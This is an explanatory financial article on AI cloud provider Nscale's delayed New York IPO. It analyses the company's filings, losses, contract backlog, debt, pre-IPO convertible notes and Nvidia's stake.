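# Nscale's planned New York listing (NSCL): valuation, investor demand and the delay to 2027

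## What Nscale filed and where the listing stands

Nscale, a London company that rents out computing capacity for artificial intelligence, filed publicly on 18 September 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It plans to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. As of 6 December 2026, it has not named a price or sold any shares to the public. Bloomberg reported on 3 December that the listing had moved to 2027. People familiar with the plans expected it in the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could still change or even move earlier, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese account of the news.

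Nscale filed a registration statement on Form S-1, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it can sell shares to the public. The statement contains the prospectus that investors receive. Nscale (2026) announced the filing from London the same day. The spaces for the share count and price were blank, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) called standard for a first filing. According to the article, investors should watch the next amendment because the valuation would appear there. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported that the spaces were still blank in the amendment Nscale filed on 12 November.

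### The company

Nscale is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company that builds or leases data centres mainly to rent out AI chips, unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud businesses also host websites, databases and office software. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nscale says in its prospectus that it depends heavily on one supplier, Nvidia, which is also a shareholder.

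Nscale came out of cryptocurrency mining. *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, from The Next Web, traces it to the Australian miner Arkon Energy and to its founder, Josh Payne. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) dates the spin-off to early 2024. Miners run warehouses full of computers on cheap electricity to earn digital coins, so they know how to find sites with the large power connections that AI data centres also need. Nscale has since moved into software. In July 2026 it announced the $1.65 billion purchase of Anyscale, a San Francisco company whose tools help customers use AI chips more efficiently.

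At the end of August, Nscale had five data centres running in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, with about 25,000 GPUs in total. Four were colocation sites, which Nscale shares with other organisations, according to Deutscher's *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026), published on the day of the filing. The November prospectus lists seven sites and 50,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), so the number of running GPUs doubled in two and a half months. Nscale counts 461,000 GPUs as "active and contracted", but roughly nine in ten of those are not yet running.

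Most of the planned growth is at four large hubs in Norway, Portugal, Texas and West Virginia, each with at least 200 megawatts of power. The biggest is Monarch, a campus of about 2,250 acres in West Virginia, where Nscale expects as much as 2 gigawatts by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts by 2031. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In August, three weeks before it filed, Nscale was operating five sites with a total of 55 megawatts. The first stage of Monarch alone would be about 36 times as large.

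Nscale's main customers are Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their contracts with Nscale have a total value of $103.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*. This is the amount customers would pay over the life of the signed contracts if Nscale delivers everything. Anthropic's share is $44.6 billion over six years, for about 460 megawatts at Monarch. Before Anthropic's deal, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew over the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Microsoft remains a customer in Norway, where it agreed in April to add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to its existing lease at Narvik. A newer customer, the robot maker Figure AI, has committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs in a deal that also gives Nscale a stake in Figure.

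Nscale describes its contracts as take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for capacity once Nscale has delivered it, whether or not the customer uses it. This protects Nscale if a client loses interest in a finished data centre, but it gives much less protection for data centres that have not been built, which account for most of the contracted capacity. Nscale made a net loss of $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, and it needs outside money to build. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) highlights a sentence from the company's November amendment: "We will require additional capital to fund our business." The IPO was meant to supply some of that capital.

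### From a filing to a price

A company seeking a US listing normally starts by sending the SEC a confidential draft registration statement. SEC staff send back comments, and the company revises the draft, often more than once. In a typical case, Beta, an electric aircraft maker, submitted its first draft in July 2025 and revised drafts in August and September, then published its S-1 on 29 September.

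The S-1 must be public for at least 15 days before the roadshow, a round of meetings in which managers and bankers present the company to investment funds. During this period, analysts and reporters can read the accounts for the first time, and the banks continue to ask large investors informally what they might pay.

Next the company files an amendment with the number of shares on offer and a proposed price range. During the roadshow that follows, the banks collect non-binding orders in an order book, which lists how many shares each fund wants and, often, the most it would pay. The company can raise the range if demand is strong, or lower it or stop the offering if demand is weak.

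On the evening before trading begins, the company and its banks set the offer price, which is what buyers of the IPO shares pay. It may fall outside the range. The exchange opens trading the next day with an auction, and from then on the price is whatever buyers and sellers agree. The company has already sold its shares by then, so if the price jumps on the first day, the gain goes to the funds that received shares the night before.

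Nscale has publicly filed its S-1 and amended it, but stopped before filing an amendment with a price range. The filing still lacks the two numbers the banks needed to start taking orders.

Companies that are ready to sell can get through these stages quickly. Alliance Laundry published its S-1 on 12 September 2025, amended it on 19 and 29 September, and had the exchange's certification for its shares on 7 October, 25 days after the first public filing. Beta filed its first public amendment after a week. Nscale took 55 days, and 金融界 noted in *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026) that the company had not updated the prospectus since September. Two companies are a small sample, and correspondence with the SEC can slow any filing. But the 15-day wait ended on 3 October, so it has not held up the listing for the past two months.

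On 10 November, two days before Nscale filed the amendment, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering whether to delay the listing until the following year. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed the story but noted that it could not verify it. The amendment is consistent with either going ahead or delaying, because fresh figures keep a filing usable whether the sale comes in two weeks or in four months.

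| Date (2026) | Event | What it gave on price |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale may list as early as September | No valuation; about $51 billion of contracted revenue |
| 21 August | Bloomberg's sources describe the size of the share sale, as Deutscher later recalled | A raise of up to $3 billion |
| 18 September | Nscale files its S-1 publicly | Price range and share count blank |
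| 10 November | The Telegraph reports a possible pause; Reuters cannot verify it | A press figure of $35 billion |
| 12 November | Nscale files its first amendment | Price range and share count still blank |
| 3 December | Bloomberg reports a move to 2027 | No price range; management had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion and investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to 东方财富网 |

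Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley lead the offering. Nscale had hired the first two by early February, when Wang and Vinn (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* that it had not yet set a timetable. Morgan Stanley had already advised the company on its purchase of the Monarch campus, according to Nscale's release on that deal. Underwriters are the banks that buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors. 24/7 Wall St. counts 23 of them, including the leads, while 杨 counts 22, made up of the three leads and 19 others.

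24/7 Wall St. also took the strong line-up of banks as a sign that the company and its bankers expected substantial demand from institutions. They may have, but banks join an offering before any fund has placed an order and earn most of their fees only if the sale goes ahead, so their presence is evidence of the bankers' hopes more than of investor demand. Eleven weeks later, the same banks still had no price range.

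### What the blank spaces leave unknown

A company's stock market valuation is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares, including those that founders and early investors keep. A hypothetical company that sells 100 million new shares at $30 each, and has a billion shares in total afterwards, raises $3 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Nscale has not provided the price or the number of shares on offer, so its valuation can't be calculated this way from its filings.

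Press coverage has filled the gap with other dollar figures, which measure different things. The $3 billion that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in August is the amount Nscale hoped to raise by selling part of the company. The $51 billion in The Next Web's headline is contracted revenue rather than a valuation, according to the article, and nearly all of it is still to come. Only the $35 billion is meant as a valuation. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* attributed it to reports of what the company would seek. By November, a headline used the phrase "$35 billion listing" without that attribution, although the listing might not take place. No investor is known to have paid a price that implies that valuation.

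In March, Nscale (2026) announced that it had raised $2 billion in a private funding round at a valuation of $14.6 billion. This valuation is much better evidence than a target because investors paid for shares at that price, but it is still not a market price. Nscale negotiated it with a small number of invited investors, including Nvidia, Dell and Lenovo, which sell the kind of equipment Nscale buys. It also reflects a single day nine months ago.

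A private company's pre-money valuation is what it is worth before new investment arrives, and its post-money valuation includes that investment. A company worth $10 billion that raises $2 billion is worth $12 billion afterwards. The two are easy to mix up when a round is large. Analysts often divide a valuation by yearly revenue to get a revenue multiple, which lets them compare companies of different sizes. Any multiple for Nscale today uses either the March price or a press figure, and its revenue is growing so fast that the choice of revenue period changes the multiple a good deal.

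The missing price also matters to some of Nscale's lenders. Three days before it filed, Nscale agreed to issue $2.1 billion of convertible loan notes to investors and another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia. A convertible loan note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms, often at an IPO. It is safer than a share because its holder remains a creditor until it converts. The value of Nscale's shares can't be inferred directly from the amount lent.

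An amendment that fills in the two blanks is the next filing that could settle any of this. SEC rules limit how old the accounts in a prospectus may be, so a March listing would probably require audited results for all of 2026. The investors who set Nscale's price would then have fuller accounts than those who looked at it this autumn.

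## What the accounts in the prospectus show

Nscale's prospectus contains audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and interim results for the first half of 2026. The November amendment added estimates for the nine months to 30 September. KPMG, the company's auditor, had neither audited nor reviewed those estimates, according to EconoTimes. Nscale cautioned that it had not finished closing its books for the quarter and that the final figures could differ materially. Revenue was $19.1 million in 2024 and $33.0 million in 2025, Rijo reported, and estimated revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about six times the total for those two years.

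### Revenue and running costs

First-half revenue rose from $10.4 million in 2025 to $140.6 million in 2026. *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge* (Holloway, 2026) gives the correct growth rate, but that rate mostly reflects how little revenue Nscale had a year earlier. The company attributed much of the increase to GPUs in Portugal and Norway that began operating in the first half of 2026.

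For the nine months to September, Nscale estimates revenue of $307.5 million, against $21.3 million a year earlier. Subtracting the first half leaves about $167 million for the third quarter, an annual rate of $668 million. The Next Web had put revenue at about $37 million in the first quarter and more than $100 million in the second. On those figures, revenue grew by roughly $67 million from the first quarter to the second and by $63 million from the second to the third. Growth was very fast, but in dollars it did not speed up over the summer. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, because a neocloud's revenue rises in steps as data centres open.

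Nscale's next increase in revenue could be large. If the 25,000 GPUs running at the end of August earned all of the third quarter's revenue, each brought in around $6,700, or about $3 an hour. At the same rate, the 50,000 running by November would earn about $1.3 billion a year. The estimate is rough because some of the new chips may have started work in September and different generations of chips rent at different prices. Still, Nscale probably now earns more than $668 million a year.

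Costs have grown along with sales. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's cost of revenue (what it spends directly on providing the service) was $189.6 million, or $1.35 for every dollar of sales. This excludes depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of chips and buildings over the years they are used. Depreciation is one of the largest costs for a company that rents out expensive chips.

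Nscale's direct costs had not always exceeded its revenue. They came to 67 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024 and 75 cents in the first half of 2025, then jumped to about $1.67 in the second half of 2025 before falling to $1.35. One plausible reason is that a data centre operator has to pay for space, power and staff before a new site is full of paying customers. If so, the ratio should keep falling as the sites in Norway and Portugal fill up, unless Nscale opens new sites faster than the existing ones fill, as it plans to do.

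Nscale estimates an operating loss of $837.5 million for the nine months, against $67.6 million a year earlier. This figure includes all the costs of running the business, including depreciation and head office, but excludes interest and other financial items. Total operating costs were therefore about $1.15 billion, or $3.72 per dollar of revenue, compared with $4.17 in the same months of 2025. That is a small improvement for a company whose revenue grew more than fourteenfold, and a business with mainly fixed costs would have improved much more. Nscale's costs have grown nearly as fast as its revenue because it is building the next set of data centres while it fills the current ones.

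### The other half of the loss

Nscale's net loss is about twice its operating loss.

| Nine months to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 million | $307.5 million |
| Operating loss | $67.6 million | $837.5 million |
| Net loss | $433.3 million | $1,691.9 million |
| Loss below the operating line | $365.7 million | $854.4 million |
| Share of the net loss below the line | 84% | about half |

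The net loss was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, against $368.9 million a year earlier. The third-quarter loss was about $672 million, so the average monthly loss rose from $170 million in the first half to $224 million in the third quarter.

The gap between an operating loss and a net loss can include interest, tax, currency movements, and changes in the value of financial instruments. EconoTimes reports the two losses but not the items between them. Nscale's debt figures make it very unlikely that interest on borrowing explains most of the gap.

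Nscale's operating loss for the first nine months of 2025 was $67.6 million. Unless it made an operating profit in the third quarter, at least $301 million of its first-half net loss came from items not counted in the operating loss. Even at 15% a year, a company would need about $4 billion of debt to owe that much interest in six months. Nscale had $78.9 million of debt at the end of 2025, according to Dina.

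Interest can explain more of the gap in 2026, but still not most of it. Debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Even if Nscale had owed the full $5.5 billion from July 1, again assuming a 15% rate, interest for the nine months would be a little over $200 million, about a quarter of the $854 million. Interest on long leases could add to this, because companies often report leases separately from debt.

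The most likely explanation for the rest is a change in the value of instruments that give investors a right to shares, such as convertible notes and warrants. US accounting rules require a company to record some of these as liabilities at their current value. If an investor makes a $100 million loan that it can convert into a fixed number of shares, and those shares rise in value to $150 million, the company may have to record another $50 million of liabilities and an equal loss, even though it has paid out no cash. A private company can report large losses this way when its valuation rises quickly, as Nscale's did. This is an inference from the size and timing of the losses, and the notes to the accounts would be needed to confirm it.

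If it is right, investors should treat the two halves of the loss differently. Losses on such instruments usually stop once the instruments turn into shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. The operating loss won't stop at the IPO, so it is the better measure of how far the business is from covering its costs. It was large even on its own, at $837.5 million in nine months. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026) emphasizes a first-half loss equal to seven times revenue, but that ratio combines both kinds of loss.

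### From contract value to revenue

The largest number in the prospectus is the $103.4 billion of total contract value at the end of August. A company can report contract value as soon as a customer signs, but it records revenue only as it delivers the service. If a customer signs a six-year, $600 million contract for a site that opens in 2028, contract value immediately rises by $600 million. The company records no revenue from the contract until 2028, and then $100 million a year.

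Nscale also reports a much smaller figure for active contracts, which 金融界 describes as those whose capacity is built and producing revenue. These came to $2.6 billion at the end of August, or 2.5% of the $103.4 billion total, as EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) also reported.

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts |
|---|---|---|
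| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion |
| Early August 2026 (press reports) | not given | about $51 billion |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion |

Even the active figure covers the whole life of contracts that have only just begun, so it does not measure revenue to date. Nscale recorded about $360 million of revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026, roughly a third of one percent of its contract value.

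The $51 billion from August is an earlier value of the same measure, which doubled in less than a month. SiliconANGLE described it as the value of Nscale's data centre contracts with customers. Nscale then signed Anthropic, whose contract is worth up to $44.6 billion. Together these come to as much as $95.6 billion, about $8 billion short of the later total. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, which relays a report by The Information, attributes the increase to Anthropic and to contracts with other AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, also traces most of it to Anthropic.

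The power figures support this. The Next Web gave Nscale's capacity in August as 831 megawatts, which must include signed contracts because only 55 megawatts were running. By the end of the month, the total had risen by about 540 megawatts to 1,370. Anthropic's contract accounts for 460 megawatts of that increase, or 85%, and its $44.6 billion is also 85% of the increase in contract value.

The $51 billion can't include Microsoft's planned 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, because that is more than the whole 831 megawatts. SiliconANGLE listed Microsoft as the site's anchor tenant based on a March letter of intent, which Microsoft later dropped. If the $51 billion had included that project, Nscale would have lost part of its contract value over the summer, and the sums above would not work.

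According to The Energy Mag, Nscale's documents for investors gave an average contract term of 5.7 years, which implies about $18 billion of revenue a year. That is 27 times annualized third-quarter revenue. The $18 billion illustrates what the contracts would bring in if they were all running at once, and Nscale did not offer it as a forecast. The company had not disclosed when the revenue would start, or how much of the contract value depends on construction milestones or other conditions. Without the start dates, an investor can't use the contract total to work out revenue for 2027 or 2028, the years that matter most for a share price today.

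Large customers have signed contracts for far more computing capacity than Nscale can supply, at prices fixed for several years. This shows demand for the capacity but not necessarily for the shares, since shareholders also need Nscale to deliver that capacity for less than the customers will pay.

### Dependence on two customers

Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% for the largest in 2025. That customer paid about $73 million in the half, and all other customers together paid about $67 million, up from about $9 million in the whole of 2025. Revenue from the largest account also grew, but more slowly, so the largest account's share fell.

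金融界 identifies Microsoft as Nscale's largest customer in 2025 and notes that Nscale declined to name its largest customer for the first half of 2026. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, given its leases in Norway.

The signed contracts suggest that Nscale will later depend more heavily on two companies than it now does on one. Microsoft accounts for about $43.8 billion of the $103.4 billion, in agreements that run to 2033, and Anthropic for up to $44.6 billion. Together they make up 85%, and all other customers share about $15 billion. Nscale will not record Anthropic's part as revenue until it has built the capacity at Monarch. A buyer therefore can't learn much from today's 52% about which customers the company will depend on in 2029.

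Such concentration is normal among neoclouds. Microsoft provided about 67% of 2025 revenue at CoreWeave, the largest listed neocloud, and 金融界 cites an estimate that Microsoft and Meta make up about half of yearly sales at Nebius, another listed rival. Lenders trust Microsoft to pay, so a contract with it is easier to borrow against than a hundred contracts with start-ups. But a customer that provides half of a supplier's revenue has strong bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal, and Microsoft and Anthropic can both rent capacity elsewhere.

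Take-or-pay terms don't oblige a customer to renew. The renewal dates matter because a data centre building can last for decades, while the chips inside it may be worth much less after five or six years. If Nscale has not earned back the cost of the chips by the end of the first contract, it will have to do so with old chips competing against newer models.

### Cash, debt and the next twelve months

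At the end of September, Nscale had $3.58 billion of cash and $5.52 billion of debt, or net debt of about $1.9 billion. Its debt had grown about 40-fold in three months, from $137.4 million.

Part of the jump comes from the convertible loan notes that Nscale sold in September. Nscale (2026) put the whole financing at $3.36 billion, but $1 billion from Nvidia was not due until about 16 November, so the September figures should not include it. Loans for equipment may account for much of the rest. Nscale has announced facilities of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. These are delayed-draw loans, which the borrower takes in stages, so Nscale may have borrowed much less than these amounts.

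金融界 gives a higher debt figure of more than $8 billion at the end of August, excluding finance from Dell. This is hard to reconcile with $5.5 billion a month later, especially as Nscale sold the convertible notes in between. The Chinese word 金融界 uses, 负债, can mean all liabilities, including leases and unpaid bills. The figure might also include loans that Nscale had arranged but not yet drawn. The $5.5 billion figure is safer for comparisons because it belongs to the same series as the December and June totals.

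The $5.5 billion of debt will affect the next set of accounts. At a hypothetical 8%, interest would be about $440 million a year, or two thirds of annualized third-quarter revenue. The nine-month results can include very little of this interest, because the company took on nearly all of the debt after June.

Nscale's $3.58 billion in cash would cover 38 months of operating losses at the average rate of $93 million a month. But Nscale also has to pay for construction. The Anthropic campus alone needs at least $30 billion more, according to Dina, which is over eight times the cash Nscale held.

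US accounting rules explain two statements in the filings that seem to conflict. Under these rules, a company's managers must judge whether it can pay what falls due in the year after its accounts are issued. If they are not confident, they must disclose "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning to stay in business. They may set out plans to remove the doubt, but a plan counts only if they will probably carry it out and it will probably work. Money that no lender or investor has promised generally doesn't count.

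金融界 reports that in the September filing, Nscale's managers found that the company's forecast funding needs depended on debt and equity that nobody had committed, which raised substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern. They concluded that Nscale could deal with this by delaying or cutting capital spending. In effect, they were saying that the company had enough money for at least 12 months if it slowed its building. *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November Nscale was telling investors it needed additional financing for 2027.

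Both statements can be true, because the September conclusion was about whether Nscale could survive the next year, while the need for money in 2027 is about whether it can carry out its plans. In November, Nscale warned that it would need more capital to fund its business "and support our growth". Fast-growing companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus, so on its own this one is weak evidence of trouble. The going-concern assessment is stronger evidence, because accounting rules prescribe the test and many companies pass it without raising any doubt.

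The plan that keeps Nscale solvent, saving cash by delaying data centres, would also delay the revenue that shareholders are paying for. Some of that revenue might never arrive, because Anthropic can end its contract if Nscale misses certain milestones. A fund that buys the shares is therefore relying on Nscale being able to keep borrowing.

### What a buyer could learn from the accounts

The accounts are good evidence that Nscale can open data centres and that customers pay for them. Revenue rose from about $11 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $167 million a year later, a change too large to result from accounting choices. The accounts are also good evidence of the scale of the spending. The $837.5 million operating loss may change somewhat in the final figures, but it won't become a profit.

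It is much harder to tell whether a finished data centre makes money, because the company-wide totals combine sites full of paying customers with sites that only have costs. For example, a company might have one data centre that earns $100 million a year and costs $70 million to run, and another under construction that costs $60 million. It would lose $30 million, the same as a company with two finished sites that each lose $15 million. The first company should become profitable when its second site opens, while the second would lose more with every site it added. Investors would need results for individual sites, or for a period when Nscale opened little new capacity, to tell which company it resembles.

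The answer also depends on how long the chips last. A company that spends $3 billion on GPUs and expects to use them for six years records $500 million of depreciation a year. If it expects to use them for four years, it records $750 million, which makes its reported annual loss $250 million larger even though it spent the same cash. Nobody yet knows how much customers will pay in 2031 to use a chip installed in 2026. A buyer comparing Nscale with other neoclouds would have to check that they all assume a similar chip life.

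Nscale has earned roughly $360 million in revenue since the start of 2024, but only about $52 million of that falls in the audited years. The company qualifies for a US rule that lets smaller companies show two years of audited accounts instead of three. A third year would have added little for a business that took its present name in May 2024. Audited results for 2026 would add far more because they would cover most of the revenue Nscale has ever earned and include a full quarter of interest on the new debt.

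Until then, the value of active contracts is probably the most useful figure to follow, because it rises only when capacity starts operating for a customer. It rose from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November, while the total including unbuilt capacity grew by 2%.

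## What private investors paid before the listing

Nscale has raised about $6.6 billion from share sales and convertible notes since December 2024, assuming Nvidia paid the $1 billion it had promised for November. The last round known to have set a share price was the Series C in March 2026, at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Half of the money came after that round, through notes whose conversion price depends on the IPO price.

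The early rounds were much smaller. Nscale secured $155 million in December 2024, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. In September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion in its Series B funding round, led by Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. Nscale (2025) described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than the company took. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). This implies a value of about $3.1 billion for the whole company. The figure is rough because Aker and Nscale had to agree on a value for the land, which was the site of a planned data centre.

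Six days later, Nscale (2025) announced another $433 million through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. An investor in a SAFE pays immediately but receives shares only when the company next sells shares at a set price. The investor usually gets a discount to that price, or a limit on the valuation used to calculate their own price.

### The Series C

Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led the $2 billion Series C, and Nvidia, Dell, Citadel and Jane Street also took part. The $14.6 billion valuation was nearly five times the value implied by Aker's purchase less than six months earlier.

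Nscale's $14.6 billion valuation probably includes the $2 billion it raised in the round. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company was valued at that amount "after raising $2 billion", which suggests a post-money figure, and headline valuations of private companies are usually post-money. If so, investors valued the existing business at $12.6 billion and received 13.7% of the company for their $2 billion. If the figure was pre-money, Nscale was worth $16.6 billion after the round and the investors received 12%.

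Nscale's $2 billion total in March included $433 million from the October SAFE, so about $1.57 billion was new. The SAFE investors may have paid less per share than the others. With a hypothetical 20% discount, their $433 million would have bought shares worth $541 million at the March price. A headline valuation multiplies the newest investors' price by all the shares, so it can be higher than the valuation implied by what others in the same round paid.

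Investors valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, more than 400 times its 2025 revenue. They were paying for $38 billion of signed contracts and the sites to serve them, rather than for current sales. The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers*, published shortly after the round, called Nscale the riskiest AI firm, a label the column had earlier given to CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. It also noted that Nscale appeared to have been independent for only about six months.

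The price is also out of date. Since March, Nscale has signed Anthropic and more than doubled its contract value, but it has also lost Microsoft as the planned tenant at Monarch and reported a billion-dollar loss for the half-year.

### The September financing

Nscale returned to private investors shortly before it filed for the IPO. On 4 September, KSL's *Nscale seeks about $3.5 billion pre-IPO funding, source says* carried a report, based on one unnamed source, that the company was in talks to raise about $3.5 billion. Daniel Loeb's hedge fund Third Point would lead a $1.5 billion convertible note financing, and Nvidia would provide about $2 billion.

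Three weeks later, Nscale announced a $3.36 billion pre-IPO round led by Third Point. The other investors included Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). Goldman Sachs, one of the lead banks on the IPO, placed the notes.

The published totals differ because Nscale disclosed Nvidia's part in stages.

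| Stage (2026) | Identified as Nvidia's | Rest of the financing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks reported on 4 September | about $2 billion | $1.5 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Agreement of 15 September, as first disclosed | up to $1 billion | $2.1 billion | up to $3.1 billion |
| Announcement of 25 September | $1 billion, due in November | $2.36 billion | $3.36 billion |
| After the November amendment | $2 billion | about $1.36 billion | $3.36 billion |

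The part not identified as Nvidia's grew by $260 million in the ten days between the agreement and the closing, when Nscale received $2.36 billion for it, according to 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026). The amendment then showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion in total, Dina reported, citing Bloomberg. The separate November sale accounts for only $1 billion of that, so the rest was presumably included in the $2.36 billion.

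Subtracting Nvidia's investment leaves about $1.36 billion from everyone else, or 40% of the total. Nscale had sought $1.5 billion from these other investors, so on these figures they account for the whole $140 million shortfall. That 9% gap is small, and Nscale may have preferred to sell less rather than offer better terms. The difference between $1.36 billion and $2.36 billion matters more, because a reader of the September announcement could easily have thought the larger amount came from investors that don't sell chips.

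Nvidia was due to pay its second $1 billion on or around 16 November. Nscale still expected the money on that schedule when it filed the amendment four days earlier, according to EconoTimes. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day the amendment came out. Neither company is known to have confirmed the payment. Nvidia probably paid, because a signed purchase agreement normally binds a company even if its chief executive changes, but the agreement may have had conditions.

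Nvidia was to receive either notes or non-voting shares, "as applicable", probably depending on whether Nscale had listed by mid-November. If it had, Nscale could have issued the shares at the offer price. Without a listing, Nvidia would have received notes.

### How the notes turn into shares

An ordinary convertible note pays regular interest, usually runs for five to seven years and can be exchanged for a number of shares fixed in advance, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The State of the Convertible Bond Market*. Investors accept less interest because they will profit if the shares rise.

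Nscale's notes convert into shares when the listing completes, at a discount to the IPO price, so the number of shares depends on that price. Press reports describe the discount only as "double-digit" and don't give the interest rate or repayment date, so the figures below assume a 20% discount and leave out interest.

At an offer price of $20, a noteholder would convert at $16. Each $100 of notes would become 6.25 shares, worth $125 at the offer price. At an offer price of $10, the noteholder would convert at $8 and receive 12.5 shares, again worth $125. The noteholder would make 25% on paper in both cases, even though the lower price would halve Nscale's valuation.

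This changes above a valuation of $30 billion, where the conversion price stops rising, according to Stanciuc. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical company with a billion shares after its IPO.

| Offer price | Valuation | Conversion price | Shares per $100 of notes | Value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 billion | $8 | 12.5 | $125 |
| $20 | $20 billion | $16 | 6.25 | $125 |
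| $30 | $30 billion | $24 | 4.17 | $125 |
| $40 | $40 billion | $24 | 4.17 | $167 |

Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks* calls the $30 billion a valuation cap, a standard term. The cap gives noteholders a larger gain if Nscale lists at a valuation above $30 billion. It doesn't prevent such a listing, or mean that the noteholders have agreed the company is worth $30 billion. Stanciuc remarked that nobody had explained how the cap fits with a reported target of up to $35 billion. If the terms work as in the table, a listing at $35 billion would turn $100 of notes into shares worth about $146, and the other shareholders would own a smaller part of the company as a result.

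The notes would also dilute Nscale's founder and early backers if the company were valued below the cap. At a 20% discount, the full $3.36 billion of notes would become shares worth $4.2 billion at the offer price. Those shares would make up 14% of the company at a $30 billion valuation, rising to 21% at $20 billion, which gives the founder and early backers an extra reason to dislike a low offer price.

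The noteholders' gain is not guaranteed. According to Rijo, Nscale expects its directors, officers and substantially all its security holders to sign 180-day lock-ups, agreeing not to sell for about six months after the IPO. If the lock-ups cover the noteholders, those in the 20% example would lose money if the shares were more than 20% below the offer price by the time they could sell. So they do need a view on Nscale's value, but only that public investors won't overpay by much more than the discount.

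If there is no IPO, the notes remain a debt. Nscale would have to repay them when they fall due, with new borrowing if necessary, or agree new terms with the holders, perhaps including conversion at a negotiated price. The notes are unsecured, so if Nscale failed, a bank with a claim on particular chips or buildings would be paid from those assets first, but noteholders would still be paid before shareholders. A short delay would mainly reduce the noteholders' annualized return, because they would wait longer for the same 25% gain. Earning it over six months is much worse than over two, unless the discount grows or interest makes up the difference.

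The notes are therefore good evidence that professional investors expected Nscale to list and to stay solvent until then, but poor evidence of what they would pay for its shares.

### Nvidia as shareholder, supplier and lender

Nvidia invested in the Series B, the SAFE, the Series C and the September notes. In the Series B it also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on agreed terms, and these made it a holder of more than 5% of Nscale, according to 智通财经's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO* (2026). If Nvidia uses the warrants, it will get non-voting shares. It will be the only holder of such shares after the IPO, as Rijo notes, so it could own a large part of Nscale without a vote.

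Nvidia's influence comes from its chips, which Nscale still depends on after the investment. Nvidia has no obligation to give Nscale "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", according to the amendment, which Dina quotes from Bloomberg. Buyers of Nscale shares therefore cannot assume that Nvidia's investment guarantees a supply of chips.

The notes add a third relationship by making Nvidia a creditor until they convert. In September, 杨 had described Nvidia as a potential large creditor. Nvidia has committed $2 billion, about 60% of the financing.

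One could reasonably see Nvidia's investments as a sign of confidence in Nscale. Nvidia supplies many neoclouds and should know better than most investors which of them install chips on time and pay their bills. It has invested in Nscale repeatedly within a year, each time with more information about the company's performance. It also accepted unsecured notes, on which it could lose most of its money if Nscale failed.

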